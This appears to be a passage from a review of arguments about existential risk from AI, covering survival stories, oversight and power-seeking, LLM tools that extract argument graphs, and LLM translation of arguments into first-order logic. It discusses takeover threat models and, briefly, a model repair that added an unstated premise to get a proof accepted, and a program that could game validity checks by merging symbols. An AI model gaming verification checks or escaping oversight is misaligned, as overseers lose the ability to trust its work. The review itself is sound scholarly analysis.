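Several philosophers have published replies. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that widespread job losses could create the political pressure for a ban even if there is no accident. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that labour unrest has tended to delay automation without ending it, and that a ban in Europe might have no effect on the United States or China.

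Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability that humanity is destroyed by multiplying the chances that each of the four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The calculation assumes that humanity is destroyed if all four stories fail, which the original argument does not need to assume. Cappelen and colleagues state this assumption and note that adding an option for other survival stories would relax it. Because the original argument is valid, humanity can survive only if one of its two premises is false, but validity does not guarantee that the four stories cover every way for that to happen.

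Leonard Dung describes a possible fifth story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist, people control none of them, and each stops the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had treated such cases as a kind of oversight, but in their response they are happy to add a fifth story. Dung thinks a catch-all story for everything else would not solve the general problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios nobody has thought of. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the catch-all. A catch-all with a 50% chance of success halves the 6.25%. If it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the figure falls to about 0.4%.

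Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's, which can miss routes to catastrophe, give a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point about the upper bound in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party. The list may be incomplete, but it probably includes the real reason.

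Vredenburgh questions whether a plateau would keep humanity safe, because fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and the armed forces could make both so fragile that a single shock brings them down. Cappelen and colleagues reply that systems able to cause extinction over hundreds of years are powerful enough for premise 1, so this would not be a technical plateau. Their definition saves the argument but has much the same drawback as stretching the word "frailty". Evidence that AI has stopped improving would no longer be enough to show that we had reached a plateau.

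Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, looks for hidden premises in the support for premise 2. Part of that support is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some things, such as power, are useful for so many goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably seek them. Svarc's countermodel is a parent who wants enough power to look after the children, but does not always want more. Getting from seeking power to destroying humanity requires the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of goals an AI might have, its best strategy is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that premise in the paper.

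Cappelen and colleagues respond that they meant only to show that alignment is less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail. For that purpose, instrumental convergence need only lower the probability of success by a few percentage points. On this reading the argument from instrumental convergence is inductive, and an analyst who added premises until it became valid would attribute to them a claim they do not make. The response also leaves premise 2 without a full defence, since lowering the chance of alignment by a few percentage points cannot show that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity.

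## Extracting argument graphs from text with language models

Reconstructing one argument by hand is slow, and the MTAIR team needed several people to map a whole debate. A language model can read a paper and write out a graph in minutes. At least two systems do this for arguments about AI risk. AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling) turns a document into a Bayesian network. PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs) turns interviews into short chains of premises and compares the chains to find where the speakers disagree.

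### AMTAIR: from text to structure

Valentin Meyer (2025) built AMTAIR for a master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The chapter *AMTAIR* describes extraction in two stages, structure and probability.

To extract the structure, the program sends the document to a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude. In the prompt, Meyer tells the model to find the causal model implicit in the text, without evaluating or improving it. The language model picks out the outcome the author is concerned with, lists the factors that influence it, gives each factor its possible states (usually true and false) and writes the result in Argdown.

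In AMTAIR, Meyer uses an indented Argdown line with a plus sign to mark a cause of the line above it, whereas in an argument map it would mark a reason to believe that line. The code that reads the output treats plus and minus signs the same, so a factor that lowers the risk, such as a product recall, looks the same in the graph as one that raises it. Only the probabilities can show the difference.

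Some links in an argument are not causal. Carlsmith's sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is largely a value judgement, but AMTAIR represents it as an arrow from one event to another. People who extract graphs by hand have the same difficulty. In the appendix *Bucknall Case Study*, Meyer asks whether a regime's use of AI to monitor its citizens causes stable repression or is part of what stable repression means.

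Meyer illustrates the first stage with a short passage. It says that artificial general intelligence will probably improve itself rapidly, that the resulting systems could seek power, and that without solved alignment this would threaten humanity. The extracted structure is a simple chain:

```
AGI development → intelligence explosion → power-seeking → existential risk
```

The chain leaves out the condition that alignment is unsolved, so it has no node that a reader could change to estimate how much alignment research would reduce the risk.

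### AMTAIR: from structure to probabilities

Next, the program writes questions about the probability of each node. In the example of rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, it asks ten questions about the grass alone. The four rows of the grass's probability table would be enough, because the other answers can be calculated from them and the numbers for rain and the sprinkler. Asking all ten allows the answers to contradict each other. In Meyer's results for this example, two figures seem to be swapped. The sprinkler has an overall probability of 0.45 and wet grass has 0.32, but the other numbers imply the reverse. The wrong probability of disempowerment in the Carlsmith network is also a figure that could have been calculated from the others.

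A language model answers the questions, and the program stores the answers in BayesDown, which is Meyer's extension of Argdown. For Carlsmith's report, AMTAIR produced 23 nodes, 29 arrows and more than 100 questions. Here is one of the nodes, with the names of the states shortened:

```
[Deployment_Decisions]: Decisions to deploy potentially misaligned AI systems. {
  "priors": {"p(DEPLOY)": "0.70", "p(WITHHOLD)": "0.30"},
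  "posteriors": {
    "p(DEPLOY | incentives STRONG, deception TRUE)": "0.90",
    "p(DEPLOY | incentives STRONG, deception FALSE)": "0.75",
    "p(DEPLOY | incentives WEAK, deception TRUE)": "0.60",
    "p(DEPLOY | incentives WEAK, deception FALSE)": "0.30"
  }
}
```

The "priors" are the overall probabilities of the two decisions. Meyer's "posteriors" are the rows of the node's probability table. In one row, for example, developers deploy the AI with probability 0.90 if the incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive.

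None of these numbers is among Carlsmith's six credences. According to Meyer, the model used Carlsmith's estimates where they existed and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. The second prompt tells the model to "estimate" the probabilities. As printed in the thesis, this prompt has places for the questions and the Argdown, but not for the original document. Unless the model received the document in some other way, it could have obtained Carlsmith's figures only from its training. BayesDown also has no field for a number's source, so a reader cannot tell Carlsmith's estimates from the model's.

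This matters when someone uses the network to assess a policy. In one of Meyer's examples, mandatory safety certification lowers the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. Meyer attributes the 0.7 to Carlsmith's original model, but it is not one of Carlsmith's credences. It matches the 0.70 in the fragment above, which seems to be the language model's estimate.

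### Which AMTAIR figures are measurements

Meyer leaves a full test of AMTAIR's accuracy to future work, but readers could mistake several figures in the thesis for results of such a test.

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| 23 nodes, 29 arrows and over 100 questions for Carlsmith's report | Size of the actual output |
| 4 to 6 hours to extract one paper by hand | Reported time for each of two people |
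| Under two minutes for AMTAIR to process that paper | Unclear whether Meyer measured it |
| 2 to 5 minutes from a typical document to a finished graph | Expectation |
| 70–80% structural accuracy | Level at which Meyer thinks the system would be useful |
| 80% of human accuracy | Hypothetical figure in an argument for automation |

It is unclear whether the two-minute figure was observed, because the chapter on AMTAIR reports it as a result, while *Bucknall Case Study* describes what would happen. Meyer also compared AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument with handmade versions and found high agreement on the main causal chain, but gives no score.

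*The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) presents a system for automated risk assessment and tests it on standard collections of texts in which people have marked the arguments. The system's F1 score is 94.44 out of 100 for extracting arguments and 0.81 out of 1 for sorting the relations between claims into three classes. F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

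Scores like these may not carry over to a report as long as Carlsmith's. There may be no correct graph to compare with, because reasonable experts can disagree about an argument's basic structure, as Meyer notes in the appendix *The Validation Frontier*. In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer suggests that failed extractions are still useful because they can expose ambiguities that human readers miss. But a user has to notice the failure first, which may mean reading the original closely. In the *Conclusion* chapter, Meyer says that AMTAIR has difficulty with implicit assumptions, complex conditionals and vague quantifiers, and that people should review its output when the stakes are high.

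### How PEEL works

PEEL deals with implicit assumptions more directly, by writing them down and labelling them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) applied it to the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours. They used episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except two that were unavailable.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, carry out each task separately. Koçak and colleagues call them workers. A third model, GPT-4.1, is the integrator. It checks both answers against the source material and decides on a final version, which can differ from both. The models go through these steps:

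1. Summarise each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. Extract the guest's conclusions and the premises for each one, and mark every premise as explicit or implicit.
3. Label each conclusion by topic, and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. Pair optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and find the claims on which they conflict.

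The models extract premises from summaries of the transcripts, so they miss anything the summaries leave out. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the output and accepted nearly all of it, but they also worked from the summaries.

PEEL sorts premises into five types. The last column of the table gives the share of each type that speakers left unstated.

| Type | What it asserts | Example | Implicit |
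|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | A perpetual motion machine is impossible (Roman Yampolskiy) | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (Yann LeCun) | 4.9% |
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | Good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones (LeCun) | 32.3% |
| Definitional | What a term means or covers | Claims that nobody can test are not science (Marc Andreessen) | 39.7% |
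| Evaluative | Something is good, bad or desirable | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 42.5% |

As Andreessen's remark about proof shows, the evaluative type includes standards of evidence as well as moral values.

Three operators connect the premises. A plus sign joins premises that work together. A double arrow leads from premises to what they support. A caret (^) attaches a value judgement to a claim, as in "AI will take many jobs ^ that would be bad".

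Part of an argument by the computer scientist Yampolskiy shows how PEEL combines explicit and implicit premises. He says that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. PEEL adds the implicit premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and joins the two with a plus sign. These premises don't show that the task is impossible, since somebody could do it for the first time, so the double arrow doesn't mean that an argument is valid. Ordinary code checks that each chain is well formed, for example that its premises connect to the conclusion, but Koçak and colleagues do not assess whether the reasoning is good.

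PEEL extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and a typical chain has four to seven premises. For 76.0% of the conclusions, the supporting argument has at least one implicit premise. That percentage depends on how much the models add. They treat each argument as if the speaker meant it to be coherent, and add the premises that seem to be missing. An analyst who added premises until every argument was valid would probably get a higher percentage.

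Guests usually state their facts and forecasts but are much more likely to leave definitions and values unsaid. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers regard these as uncontroversial, perhaps wrongly. Some are uncontroversial. For example, PEEL completes an argument by the historian Yuval Noah Harari by adding the premise that destroying the foundations of human society would be extremely bad.

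### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

On existential risk, PEEL found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. These form 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after excluding pairs from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of those 9,182 pairs (82.0%) as conclusions that one speaker could not hold together. The share was only 36.9% in the debate about jobs and 25.7% in the debate about AI and human relationships. In those two debates, optimists and pessimists often make claims that could both be true.

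Within each conflicting pair, PEEL identifies divergences, which are incompatible claims about the same proposition. A divergence is a root if it doesn't depend on any other, and derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root. The table compares the types of divergence with the types of premise in the same arguments, averaged over the pairs.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of all divergences | Share of roots |
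|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-fifths of the premises but two-thirds of the roots. Factual claims are the most common premises, but their share of the disagreements between the two sides is much smaller than their share of the premises.

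The same conclusion can appear in up to 106 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Koçak and colleagues account for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. The 95% confidence interval is then about 6 to 17 percentage points for the excess of causal roots over causal premises, and about 11 to 19 points for the excess for forecasts. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for either excess.

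Interview dates could explain part of the result for forecasts, because paired statements can be as much as eight years apart. A guest who dismissed the risk in 2018 had seen much weaker AI systems than one who was alarmed in 2026.

PEEL also groups each side's arguments by the causal mechanism they rely on. The most common pessimistic mechanism, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. The most common optimistic one, with 10 chains from 10 speakers, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. These counts measure how common an argument is among Fridman's guests, not how strong it is. Koçak and colleagues matched the two sides' lists by hand, so PEEL does not automatically produce a map of the whole debate.

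### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run. The two appeared on separate episodes. PEEL finds seven divergences between them, three of which are roots:

- **Forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which leaves time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves.
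- **Causal:** LeCun thinks that good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.
- **Factual:** LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. PEEL sets this against the same claim by Yampolskiy, that there is no second chance.

The other four divergences depend on the forecast. In one, LeCun compares safe AI to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable over decades, while Yampolskiy compares it to a perpetual motion machine. According to PEEL, it would be more useful to argue about how gradually AI will improve than about which analogy is better.

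However, the claims PEEL sets against each other are not strictly incompatible. AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. Countermeasures may also have followed every past breakthrough, even if nobody would survive an existential catastrophe to develop one. Here Yampolskiy disputes the inference from LeCun's historical claim rather than the claim itself, so his objection is an undercut. PEEL has no label for undercuts and records this one as a disagreement about facts. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their types do not separate disagreement about a claim from disagreement about what counts as good grounds for it.

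### Whether the texts hide disagreements about values

Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy do not differ over values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But neither extracted chain contains an evaluative premise, explicit or implicit, so PEEL had no values to compare. The two could well differ over how much risk is acceptable. LeCun argues that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Someone might accept both claims about a system and would still have to decide whether to build it, which depends partly on values.

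Koçak and colleagues consider a general version of this objection, which is that speakers often leave their values unsaid, so someone analyzing what they say may mistake silence for agreement. They reply in part that PEEL recovers implicit premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found were implicit.

This works in some cases. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes AI companions, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with them make users feel better. In another episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that he values and prefers real human interaction. PEEL adds Huberman's unstated premise that replacing human contact with AI in dating is undesirable, and it classifies every divergence between the two as evaluative.

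PEEL can only recover a value that the speaker's argument seems to need. In the summarising step, the models keep a guest's ethical beliefs only if the guest used them to support a view about AI. A value that influences a guest's opinion but never comes up in the interview does not reach the extraction step, and the 42.5% figure does not measure how many such values exist.

The result for values also depends on counting only the roots. Evaluative disagreements make up 11.1% of the roots, clearly less than the 16.6% of premises that are evaluative. They make up 16.1% of all divergences, and the 95% interval for the difference from the premises includes zero. Koçak and colleagues write that their conclusions also hold for all divergences, but their supplementary figures do not support this for values. PEEL found disagreements about values roughly as often as the number of evaluative premises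 would predict, and then classed many of them as derivative. To do this, the models had to judge whether a disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled a different one, which is hard to know about people who never spoke to each other.

They also reply that researchers in a separate project brought opposing experts together for months and, too, traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts rather than moral conflict. This is better evidence because the experts had months to ask about each other's values. Still, people can spend months discussing how likely a catastrophe is without asking how likely it would have to be before they would stop building AI.

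## Translating English arguments into first-order logic

PEEL does not test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but a program can once someone has translated the argument into first-order logic. Recent language models translate most single sentences correctly when told which predicates to use. Researchers know much less about how well models choose the predicates themselves.

### What a translation has to contain

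People often describe autoformalization as turning a sentence into a formula with the same meaning. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, argue that a formula alone is not enough. They give the example "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B", which becomes:

Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B)

We guess what the symbols mean from their names. If we rename them to get P₁(c₁) ∧ P₂(c₂) ∧ R(c₁, c₂), a solver treats the formula exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell whether it is faithful to the English. Brunello and colleagues therefore define the output as a formula together with three other things:

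- a signature, which lists the names and predicates
- a labelling, which gives the meaning of each one in English, such as "x is a cube"
- a theory, which contains background axioms, such as that no cube is a tetrahedron

A formula correctly translates an English text if, given the meanings of its symbols and the accompanying axioms, it is true exactly when the text is true. Most existing systems output only the formula, so the reader has to guess the meanings and axioms.

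This definition splits the task into choosing a vocabulary and translating into one already chosen. The survey shows the difference with three translations of "Every student passed some exam".

| Formula | What it cannot express |
|---|---|
| ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)) | Which exam a student passed |
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) | What grade the student got |
| ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g))) | Anything about an exam beyond who took it and the grade |

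All three formulas are acceptable, but different things follow from them. If we add that Ann is a student, a solver can use either formula that contains the predicate Exam to infer that there is at least one exam. It can't infer this from the formula with PassedSomeExam, because the name of a predicate is only a label to the solver.

A sentence can also be ambiguous after we have fixed the vocabulary. "Every student passed some exam" might mean that there is one particular exam that they all passed:

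∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

### Three translations of an AI risk premise

The second premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument is that if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Here are three ways to write it:

| Vocabulary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Whole statements | PowerfulAI → HumanityDestroyed |
| Individual systems | ∀x ((AI(x) ∧ Powerful(x)) → Destroys(x, humanity)) |
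| Systems and times | ∀x ∀t ((AI(x) ∧ Powerful(x, t)) → ∃u (After(u, t) ∧ Destroys(x, humanity, u))) |

If we translate the other premise and the conclusion to match, the argument is valid in all three vocabularies, so a validity check gives us no reason to prefer one. But the vocabularies differ in which objections a critic can state. In the oversight story, people disable a dangerous system after it becomes powerful and before it destroys humanity, so a critic needs a vocabulary that can refer to times. Stating Dung's story, in which many AI systems each stop the others from taking over, requires a vocabulary that can at least refer to individual systems.

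The richer formulas are also stronger than the English sentence, because they require each powerful system to destroy humanity. If a thousand systems destroyed humanity together but none did it alone, the English sentence would be true and both formulas would be false.

A predicate's name can also mislead readers. Cappelen and colleagues count some outcomes short of extinction as destroying humanity, but a reader who sees only Destroys(x, humanity) will probably think of extinction. The translation also needs background axioms. Suppose a critic argues that people will disable every powerful system in time, so none will destroy humanity. Unless we add an axiom that a disabled system destroys nothing, a solver can find a countermodel in which a disabled system destroys humanity.

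### The pipeline

A full pipeline has five steps:

1. Choose the vocabulary and write down what each symbol means.
2. Translate the premises and the conclusion into formulas.
3. Check the syntax, for example that every variable belongs to a quantifier and that a predicate always takes the same number of arguments.
4. Have a solver search for a countermodel, by giving it the premises and the negation of the conclusion and asking whether they can all be true.
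5. If a check fails, send the error message back to the language model and ask for a repair.

A language model translates the argument into logic and repairs the translation, and ordinary programs check it. Many systems have no separate first step for choosing predicates, so the model invents them as it translates. Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work. Logic-LM used the solver's error messages to repair translations, and LINC made several translations and took a majority vote on the answer.

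Repair makes more formulas run, but they may still be wrong. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested repair on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Without repair, 88% of GPT-4o's programs ran and 36% of its answers were right. With up to two rounds of repair, 97% ran and 46% of the answers were right. With up to three, 98% ran but only 37% of the answers were right. The test has only 230 questions, so part of the drop from 46% to 37% may be chance.

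*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) compares acceptance by a proof assistant with faithfulness to the source. A model translated everyday inferences from the e-SNLI dataset for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, whose logic is richer than first-order logic. After up to five rounds of repair, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the outputs, but only 63.3% were both accepted and judged faithful by a language model. The second figure is rough, because the judge agreed with human annotators only about 70% of the time on this dataset. In a mild case of altering the axioms to complete a proof, one repair added the premise that someone was human, which the source did not state, and the model checking each statement against the source did not flag the addition.

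### Voting and pruning

Majority voting helps if a model makes different mistakes on different attempts, but it returns the wrong answer if the model misreads a sentence the same way most of the time. When Ni and colleagues imitated LINC's voting on AR-LSAT with GPT-4o, accuracy levelled off at about 45% after ten translations.

Their own method, Draft-and-Prune, produces more varied attempts. Twenty times, the model writes a plan in English that lists the objects in the puzzle and explains how to encode each rule, and then writes a program from that plan. The solver tests every answer option against each program. The system discards any program that allows no answer or more than one, then picks the most common answer among the remaining programs. With GPT-4, the method is 78.4% accurate, compared with 45.1% if the system keeps all the programs that run. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reach 94%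 and 96% with the same method.

Discarding programs works so well because every exam question has exactly one right answer. Someone checking an argument about AI risk does not know in advance whether the conclusion follows, so finding that it does or doesn't would not be a reason to discard the translation. A wrong program can also give a single answer. With GPT-4, the final answer was still wrong 14.5% of the time when at least one program remained.

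The strongest models may not need formulas to solve these puzzles. Kimi K2.5 scored 95.7% when it reasoned in English and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. Formulas still have the advantage that a person can inspect them and a solver can check the inference.

### Translating a sentence piece by piece

*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) divides translation into smaller steps. At each step, a language model identifies only the outermost structure of a sentence, such as an "or", a "not" or an "all". It rewrites the parts as separate sentences, then splits those in the same way. Ordinary code assembles the pieces into a formula. With models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, the method produces syntactically valid formulas for up to 99% of sentences.

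Putra and colleagues test the meaning of the translations by having their system judge whether a conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them or is left open. The system is right 26% to 41% of the time on FOLIO, a set of short stories that experts wrote and formalized, and LogicNLI, a simpler dataset. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time.

The abstract of the NL2Logic paper reports a 30% improvement in semantic correctness over the best earlier methods. In the main results, the average gain is about 12 percentage points on FOLIO and 23 on LogicNLI. The earlier method used for comparison often produced formulas with invalid syntax, so it scored below chance with most of the models. With the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, it scored 61% on FOLIO, compared with 40% for NL2Logic. NL2Logic does better on ProofWriter, which consists of simple facts and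 rules, reaching up to 91% as part of Logic-LM, counting only formulas that run.

The paper's own worked example shows how a valid formula can go wrong. The sentence is that Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. The printed formula is:

(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))

If Aware(x) means "x is aware that caffeine is a drug", the formula means that students are aware and non-students are not, which is the opposite of the English. If Aware(x) means "x is unaware", the formula is correct. No syntax check or solver can determine which meaning is intended, but labelling the predicate would.

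### Translating back into English

We can also check a formula by having a model translate it back into English without seeing the original sentence. Another model then compares the two sentences. Alternatively, a model translates the new sentence into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false.

This fails if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. Suppose it translates "Some AI systems seek power" as:

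∃x (AI(x) → SeeksPower(x))

An "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, so this formula is true as long as something that isn't an AI system exists, such as a teapot. The correct formula has ∧ in place of the arrow. But a model that wrote the wrong formula may well translate it back as "Some AI systems seek power" and then write the same formula again, in which case the two formulas match and the check passes.

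*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested this kind of round trip with models of up to 7 billion parameters. On ProofWriter, the round trip accepted 90% of correct formulas but rejected only 22% of those with a deliberate error. On LongFaithCheck, a set of longer sentences made for the test, it accepted about 1% of the correct formulas and rejected 99% of the wrong ones. Asking a model directly whether a formula was right also worked badly on LongFaithCheck. The best model accepted almost every correct formula, but also half of the wrong ones. Larger models would probably do better with both methods.

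### Checking against a grammar

Clark and Katz's own system, FOL-Proof, checks a language model's translation of a sentence without using a language model as the judge. A hand-written grammar of English produces possible readings of the sentence, and fixed rules turn them into formulas. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The system certifies the formula if it finds a match. If it finds none, it rejects the formula when it has searched every reading it can handle and abstains when the search is incomplete.

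Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to check translations by three small models. Its decisions agreed with the reference formulas at least 99.7% of the time on each of four benchmarks. Some of these decisions were easy, since 43% of the outputs on LongFaithCheck were malformed. FOL-Proof could also help repair well-formed translations that it had rejected. Among 500 such translations, asking the model to try again fixed 5%, describing the error fixed 23%, and showing the model complete formulas for the nearest readings fixed 63%.

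FOL-Proof certifies 78% of ProofWriter's correct reference formulas and abstains on the rest. Whole arguments pass less often, because one uncertified premise is enough to block an argument. Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. All the program's answers were correct, but it answered only about a quarter of the ProofWriter questions.

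The system covers only a controlled fragment of English and doesn't recognise synonyms in general. Someone has to set the conventions for each new subject area, such as whether "the cat" is a name or a predicate. The grammar can also allow readings that speakers rarely intend. For example, FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". In an argument about AI, it might therefore accept "no AI systems are aligned" as a translation of "some AI systems are not aligned".

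### Why the scores conflict

The FOLIO paper reports that GPT-4 translated English into first-order logic with about 52% accuracy without examples and 62% with them. The MALLS paper reports around 80% for the same model on MALLS, a dataset that GPT-4 generated. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti et al., 2025) attributes the difference to the tests.

The FOLIO test checks whether the translated premises have the right logical relation to the translated conclusion. One bad premise can cause a failure, so a story with a single error may score no better than one with errors throughout. Wrong formulas can also pass. Take the argument that every APS system seeks power and Delta is an APS system, so Delta seeks power. Suppose a model translates the first premise as:

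∀x (APS(x) ↔ SeeksPower(x))

This translation adds the claim that everything that seeks power is an APS system, which is false of politicians who seek power. The translation still passes the test because the conclusion follows.

The MALLS test matches the predicates in a model's formula one to one with those in a reference formula, then compares the two formulas under every combination of truth values. For example, the reference for "Every country located in EU is an EU country" uses separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU. A model that combines them into CountryInEU has produced a reasonable translation, but its formula differs from the reference on one of the eight combinations, so it scores 7/8. The test also leaves out quantifiers, so a formula that begins with "some" can get full marks when the reference begins with "all".

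Some of the reference formulas are wrong. FOLIO translates "Some musicians love music" as ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true as long as something, such as a teapot, is not a musician. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the correct formula and was marked wrong. Brunello and colleagues inspected 302 sentences from FOLIO's training set on which o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini had both failed on every attempt, and found that the reference was wrong for 93 of them. Those 93 are about 6% of all the sentences they used, and the sentences they did not inspect may have more errors. The instructions for MALLS annotators allowed "A turtle has a shell and can swim" to mean that some turtle does.

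*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, a later audit by several of the same researchers, found many ambiguous and incorrect formulas in both datasets. According to Brunello and colleagues, these errors can substantially distort models' scores. The auditors have released corrected versions. Clark and Katz cite the audit as finding that up to 48% of sentences have more than one legitimate reading, so comparison with a single formula, even a corrected one, will penalise some good translations.

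### Results when the vocabulary is supplied

In their AAAI 2026 study of FOLIO and MALLS, Brunello and colleagues avoided the problem of matching symbols by giving each model a labelled signature. A solver then tested whether the model's formula was equivalent to the reference. The model o3-mini got 94% right on 159 exercises from Grade Grinder, a program that marks students' logic homework, and 80% right on 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. If o3-mini was right in all 93 cases where the FOLIO reference was wrong, its true score on FOLIO would be nearly 86%.

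The model might have memorised some of the formulas, so Brunello and colleagues also asked it to pick the right formula from a list with up to eight altered copies. One copy might have "or" in place of "and", or "some" in place of "all". The model chose correctly every time on Grade Grinder and 95% of the time on FOLIO. Memorising the dataset would not easily explain these results, because the researchers generated the altered copies for the test. Since o3-mini dates from early 2025, current models may well do better.

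The scores in this table measure different things, so they do not rank the methods.

| Source | Benchmark | Model | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | AR-LSAT | GPT-4 | The right exam answer | 78% |
| Ni and colleagues | AR-LSAT | Gemini 3 Flash | The right exam answer | 96% |
| Putra and colleagues | FOLIO | Gemma 2 27B | The right label out of three | 40% |
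| Clark and Katz | LongFaithCheck | Three models of up to 7B | The right verdict on a translation | 99.7% |
| Brunello and colleagues | Grade Grinder | o3-mini | A formula equivalent to the reference | 94% |
| Brunello and colleagues | FOLIO | o3-mini | A formula equivalent to the reference | 80% |

### From benchmark sentences to alignment prose

A typical FOLIO sentence is "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine." The Grade Grinder exercises describe simple scenes of blocks, and one handmade vocabulary covers all 159. Prose about AI risk is harder, even apart from vague words such as "power". Carlsmith's premise of Alignment Difficulty says, roughly, that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. If Unsafe covers only unsafe APS systems that look attractive, and Safe covers only safe APS systems, a model might write:

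∀x ∀y ((Safe(x) ∧ Unsafe(y)) → MuchHarder(x, y))

According to this formula, every safe system is much harder to build than every unsafe one. A single unsafe design that was also very hard to build would make it false. Carlsmith is comparing the easiest ways of building each kind, which is closer to:

∃y (Unsafe(y) ∧ ∀x (Safe(x) → MuchHarder(x, y)))

Both formulas use the same vocabulary and have valid syntax. The labelling would also have to specify that x and y range over possible designs, since these systems may not exist yet.

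Translating a page of prose also requires one set of predicates for all its sentences. Putra and colleagues note that their system translates one sentence at a time, so it turns "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice" into unrelated predicates, and the solver cannot infer one from the other. A paper about AI risk might use "takeover", "loss of control" and "disempowerment" in different places. Separate predicates would make a good argument look invalid if the author means the same thing by all three, while a single predicate would hide a gap in the argument if the author means different things.

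Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly scores the choice of vocabulary, and almost no complete systems that reliably formalize collections of English texts. Researchers usually treat a correct formula as evidence that its vocabulary was adequate. This is risky because a poor vocabulary can make an argument easier to prove. For example, a program rewarded for valid arguments could use one symbol for both "humanity is disempowered" and "an existential catastrophe occurs", which would make Carlsmith's sixth premise true by definition.

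## Errors in AI risk arguments that a validity check can and cannot catch

If a solver finds a countermodel, the argument is invalid as translated. But validity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good argument. The table lists nine common errors, with an invented example of each.

| Error | Example | Does a validity check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | AI systems will be smarter than people, so they will rule us. | Yes |
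| Swapped quantifiers | Every safeguard fails against some AI system, so some AI system defeats every safeguard. | Yes, if the translation keeps the order of "every" and "some" |
| From "possible" to "likely" | An AI system could escape from its developers, so one probably will. | Yes, if the translation keeps "could" and "probably" |
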